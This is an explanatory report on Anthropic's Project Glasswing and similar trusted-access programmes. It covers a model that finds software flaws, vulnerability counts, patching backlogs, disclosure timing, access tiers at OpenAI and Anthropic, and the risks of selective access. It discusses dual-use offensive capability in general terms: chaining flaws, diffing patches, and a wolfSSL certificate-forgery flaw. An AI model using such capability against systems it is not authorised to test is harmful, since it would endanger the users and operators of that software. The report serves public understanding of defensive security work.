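Anthropic had trained a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a few weeks it had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives three examples, which the software's maintainers have since fixed. A flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Another had survived for 16 years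 in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

A criminal could have used the same model to attack this software, and Anthropic had no safeguards strong enough to prevent that. It therefore kept the model from the public and gave it to organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before other AI developers had similar models.

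The launch partners included three large cloud providers (AWS, Google and Microsoft), the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Apple, Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, also joined. More than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in model usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. It expected partners to scan their own code and open-source code for flaws, examine finished programs without seeing the source code, and simulate attacks on their own systems.

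In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect over 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also had access.

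### What they found

By 22 May the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries and protects much of the web's traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Outsiders can't check most of the partners' total, because publishing details of unfixed flaws would help attackers.

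The evidence is better for open-source software, where Anthropic did the scanning and paid six outside security firms to check the results. By May, Anthropic and the firms had assessed 1,752 possible flaws that the model had rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% were in fact high or critical.

Some of the findings concern host infrastructure. A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) lists flaws in runc, which many container tools use to start containers, and in Firecracker, Amazon's open-source software for running small virtual machines. Cloud providers rely on programs like these to keep tenants apart.

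### One flaw, from discovery to repair

wolfSSL is an open-source library that billions of devices use to encrypt connections and check who is at the other end. Mythos Preview found that an attacker could forge the certificates used in that check, and so make a fake bank website look genuine. The US vulnerability database rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and the software company Red Hat gave it a 10, according to Hackread's *wolfSSL Vulnerability Hits IoT, Routers and Military Systems, Update to 5.9.1 Now*.

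Anthropic logged the flaw on 26 March 2026, according to its record *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026). wolfSSL's developers reserved a CVE number on 30 March and released a corrected version of the library on 8 April, 13 days after Anthropic logged the flaw. The public record appeared on 9 April, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5194* (2026).

That did not yet protect anyone's router. According to Secure IoT House, a small website on household device security, each device's maker still had to obtain the new library, rebuild the device's internal software, test it and send out the update. Some devices also need their owner to install it. In late May, about seven weeks after the fix, Hardening Lab's *Dispatch 007* reported that no major maker of network equipment had issued a security notice about the flaw. Both are minor sources, but the delay is typical of software built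 into devices. Nobody seems to have published how many devices now have the fix.

### Where the queue forms

A message on an Openwall mailing list (2026) preserved the dashboard's first figures, so readers can see how the queue for open-source projects has grown.

| Flaws in open-source projects | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
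| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

As of November, about three-quarters of the candidates were still waiting for a person to look at them. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376, and Anthropic had sent another 3,225 straight to maintainers without that check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them. The firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but maintainers had received reports on only 1,862 of the reviewed findings. Some of the others are duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that many are real flaws it hasn't had the capacity to report.

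The wait for repairs is longer still. Between the two dates, about 21 flaws were reported a day and about three were patched. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the 4,458 flaws still outstanding in November, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and will reasonably leave some minor ones unfixed. But the undercount would have to be very large to close the seven-to-one gap between reports and patches.

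Many maintainers are volunteers, and they were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written reports. Several told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. Anthropic added somewhat to the load by reporting duplicates. In November it lowered its count of reported flaws after finding that many duplicated its other findings, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

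Companies repair their own code much faster. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that at the time ran on a less capable public model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. They had paid staff who knew the code, and they didn't have to coordinate with outsiders. This suggests that Glasswing has done the most good inside the partner companies, where its effects are hardest for the public to see.

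Anthropic initially committed more to finding flaws than to fixing them. The $4 million in donations would pay about 20 engineers $200,000 each for a year, and thousands of projects would have to share them. In August, Anthropic announced a further $35 million in credits, mainly to help patch open-source software and automate the work (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). OpenAI has a similar effort with the security firm Trail of Bits, called Patch the Planet, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. AI can write a patch in minutes, but credits don't give volunteers more time to check that it works and breaks nothing else.

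### What a patch tells attackers

An attacker can compare a program's code before and after a patch to find the flaw it fixed. Releasing a patch therefore increases the danger to everyone who hasn't installed it yet. Models like Mythos Preview make this comparison faster and cheaper, so a delay of several weeks in installing a patch was tolerable a few years ago but may not be now.

Software researchers usually wait 90 days after finding a flaw before publishing the details, or about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner. Anthropic follows this convention. Before it releases the details, it publishes only a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, which reveals nothing about the flaw but lets Anthropic prove later what it knew and when. The security company VulnCheck complained that extensions and exceptions in Anthropic's policy make the actual timetable hard to follow.

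Waiting to publish details of a flaw helps less with open-source software, because the corrected code is usually public from the start. A fix without an announcement can be the worst case for users, since a skilled attacker may notice it while ordinary customers see no reason to install it quickly. Customers face a similar problem when cloud providers fix flaws without telling them.

Anthropic advises testing and installing patches faster, and keeping up protections that don't depend on any one patch, such as stronger logins and detailed logs. A hospital or power station may have to wait for a planned shutdown before it can change anything, so for such operators these protections matter more than faster patching.

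### Trusted access at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI vets customers who apply rather than picking a group of partners. It named the first participants in Trusted Access for Cyber a week after Glasswing began, and said access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards" (OpenAI, *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*, 2026). It also offered $10 million in credits (Tarre, *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names*, 2026).

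The programme is meant for defenders whose legitimate work is blocked by the safeguards on ordinary models, as happened to Hugging Face in July. In August OpenAI divided it into two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Anthropic had a smaller verification programme, which it expanded to three levels on 6 October. Glasswing members are moving into the highest level. The table draws on OpenAI's published rules and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

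| Level | Who can apply | Work it is meant for | How the company checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking patches | Identity and intended use |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Businesses | Authorised attack tests and advanced research | Separate approval, and another for the newest specialised model |
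| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Much the same as Blue | Identity and a description of the work; aims to decide in two days |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised attack tests | Proof of professional experience, and a statement that staff have had background checks; aims for two weeks |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Attack tests on systems such as power grids | Detailed review with the US government; no target |

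Both companies restrict testing to systems that the user owns or has permission to test. OpenAI also requires individuals to have a paid plan and a physical security key, which makes an approved account harder to take over.

Red access permits far more than Blue. OpenAI measured how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. Its standard model completed 1.5% of them, or 2.0% with Blue access, while the specialised model available through Red completed 95.0%. An independent researcher with Blue access can therefore get help with everyday defence but almost none with the work of professional attack testers. By late November OpenAI had also made Red the only level with relaxed safeguards on its newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

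### Revoked access in August

On 19 August, people who had passed OpenAI's checks found that their Blue access had disappeared without warning. They described the problem on OpenAI's forum, in a thread called *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*. OpenAI blamed a technical issue that affected "a limited set of users" and emailed them a way to verify their identity again. Several then failed the new check, including one who had previously had access for more than a month. Another reported being locked out of the verification process after three failures.

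OpenAI later apologised on its help pages, saying it had fixed a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. That wording suggests the fault had let through some people who shouldn't have passed. If so, reviewing them again was sensible. But on the same pages, OpenAI said that it would not accept appeals and that support staff could neither change nor explain a result. The complaints come from a small number of mostly anonymous users, and OpenAI did not say how many accounts lost access. Even so, a defender who loses a tool during an incident needs a quick answer from someone who can correct a mistake. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days.

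### The letter of 27 August

Eight days later OpenAI published an open letter warning that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated in "the coming months". More than 100 companies had signed it, including Anthropic, AWS and Microsoft, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, divides the work between four groups:

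| Group | What the letter asks for |
|---|---|
| Every organisation | Treat security almost as urgently as a live incident, fix the most dangerous weaknesses first, and protect systems that it can't patch by other means |
| Security firms and technology partners | Test defences continuously against advanced AI, help operators of essential services install tools and check fixes, and share threat intelligence |
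| Governments | Pay for defence where essential services can't, coordinate internationally, speed up trusted-access programmes, and impose costs on attackers |
| Frontier AI developers | Provide responsible access to models, significant funding, training and practical help, make AI agents traceable, and report flaws privately |

The letter contains no deadlines, sums of money or penalties for signatories that do nothing. It proposes good measures of progress, including how many organisations are protected and how quickly they contain attacks, but sets no targets and assigns nobody to collect the figures. It doesn't ask developers to delay releasing models that could make attacks easier. Many signatories also sell the AI, cloud services and security products that it recommends.

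A voluntary appeal can still work when each company benefits from acting if it expects others to act too, as in the easier version of Kunreuther and Heal's example. It is much less effective when each company would rather let someone else pay, which is largely the case with repairing open-source software.

The list of supporters grew from nearly 130 in SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge* to more than 150 in a later TechInformed report. The letter's effects are harder to identify. Anthropic expanded trusted access in October, in line with the letter's requests to developers, but it had announced the plan on 21 August, before the letter appeared.

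### Who gains from selective access

The argument for giving Mythos Preview to a few organisations first is that fixing their software protects everyone who uses it. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, millions of people outside Glasswing benefit. Releasing the model to everybody in April would have given attackers the same tool while thousands of serious flaws were still unfixed.

Selective access also gives the chosen companies a commercial advantage. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, for example, compete with security firms that were not launch partners. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued that AI developers now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced capabilities. The charge of favouritism towards allies is less convincing, since Google and Microsoft were launch partners and both compete with Anthropic. Big companies also received access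 first partly because they maintain the most widely used software.

Since August, Anthropic has been building Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, into other companies' security products to spread the benefits without handing over the model. Customers receive a suggested patch or an alert but can't instruct the model themselves, so they have little opportunity to use it for attacks. Small organisations could benefit a good deal, though Anthropic still chooses which companies may build such products.

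Dependence on the model's owner is the more serious objection. Anthropic can restrict or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Governments can also cut off access. According to Anthropic, the US government used export controls in June to order the suspension of all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Access to Mythos 5 had returned by August, but the episode supports Hugging Face's advice to have a tested substitute ready.

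Pooling discoveries also creates a new target. Anthropic holds details of many real flaws that the maintainers don't yet know about, and an intruder who copied them would have a collection of zero-days. Anthropic's security, which outside reviews rated no higher than SL3, would probably not stop a leading state. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for work like Glasswing. This would reduce the dependence on one company, but the new body would have to protect the same details from theft.

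### How long the head start lasts

In June Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027). It warned that those companies might release them without safeguards against misuse. An open-weight release would end the head start most completely, because nobody can vet who downloads the model or take it back afterwards. Anthropic also acknowledges that many generally available models can already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

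A short head start is still worth having if defenders use it to repair the most dangerous flaws in the most widely used software. At the rate maintainers patched the flaws Anthropic found in open-source software between May and November, a full year's head start would allow about 1,200 repairs. Faster scanning would add to the queue without changing that number, but more paid maintainers, better-checked reports and quicker installation would increase it.
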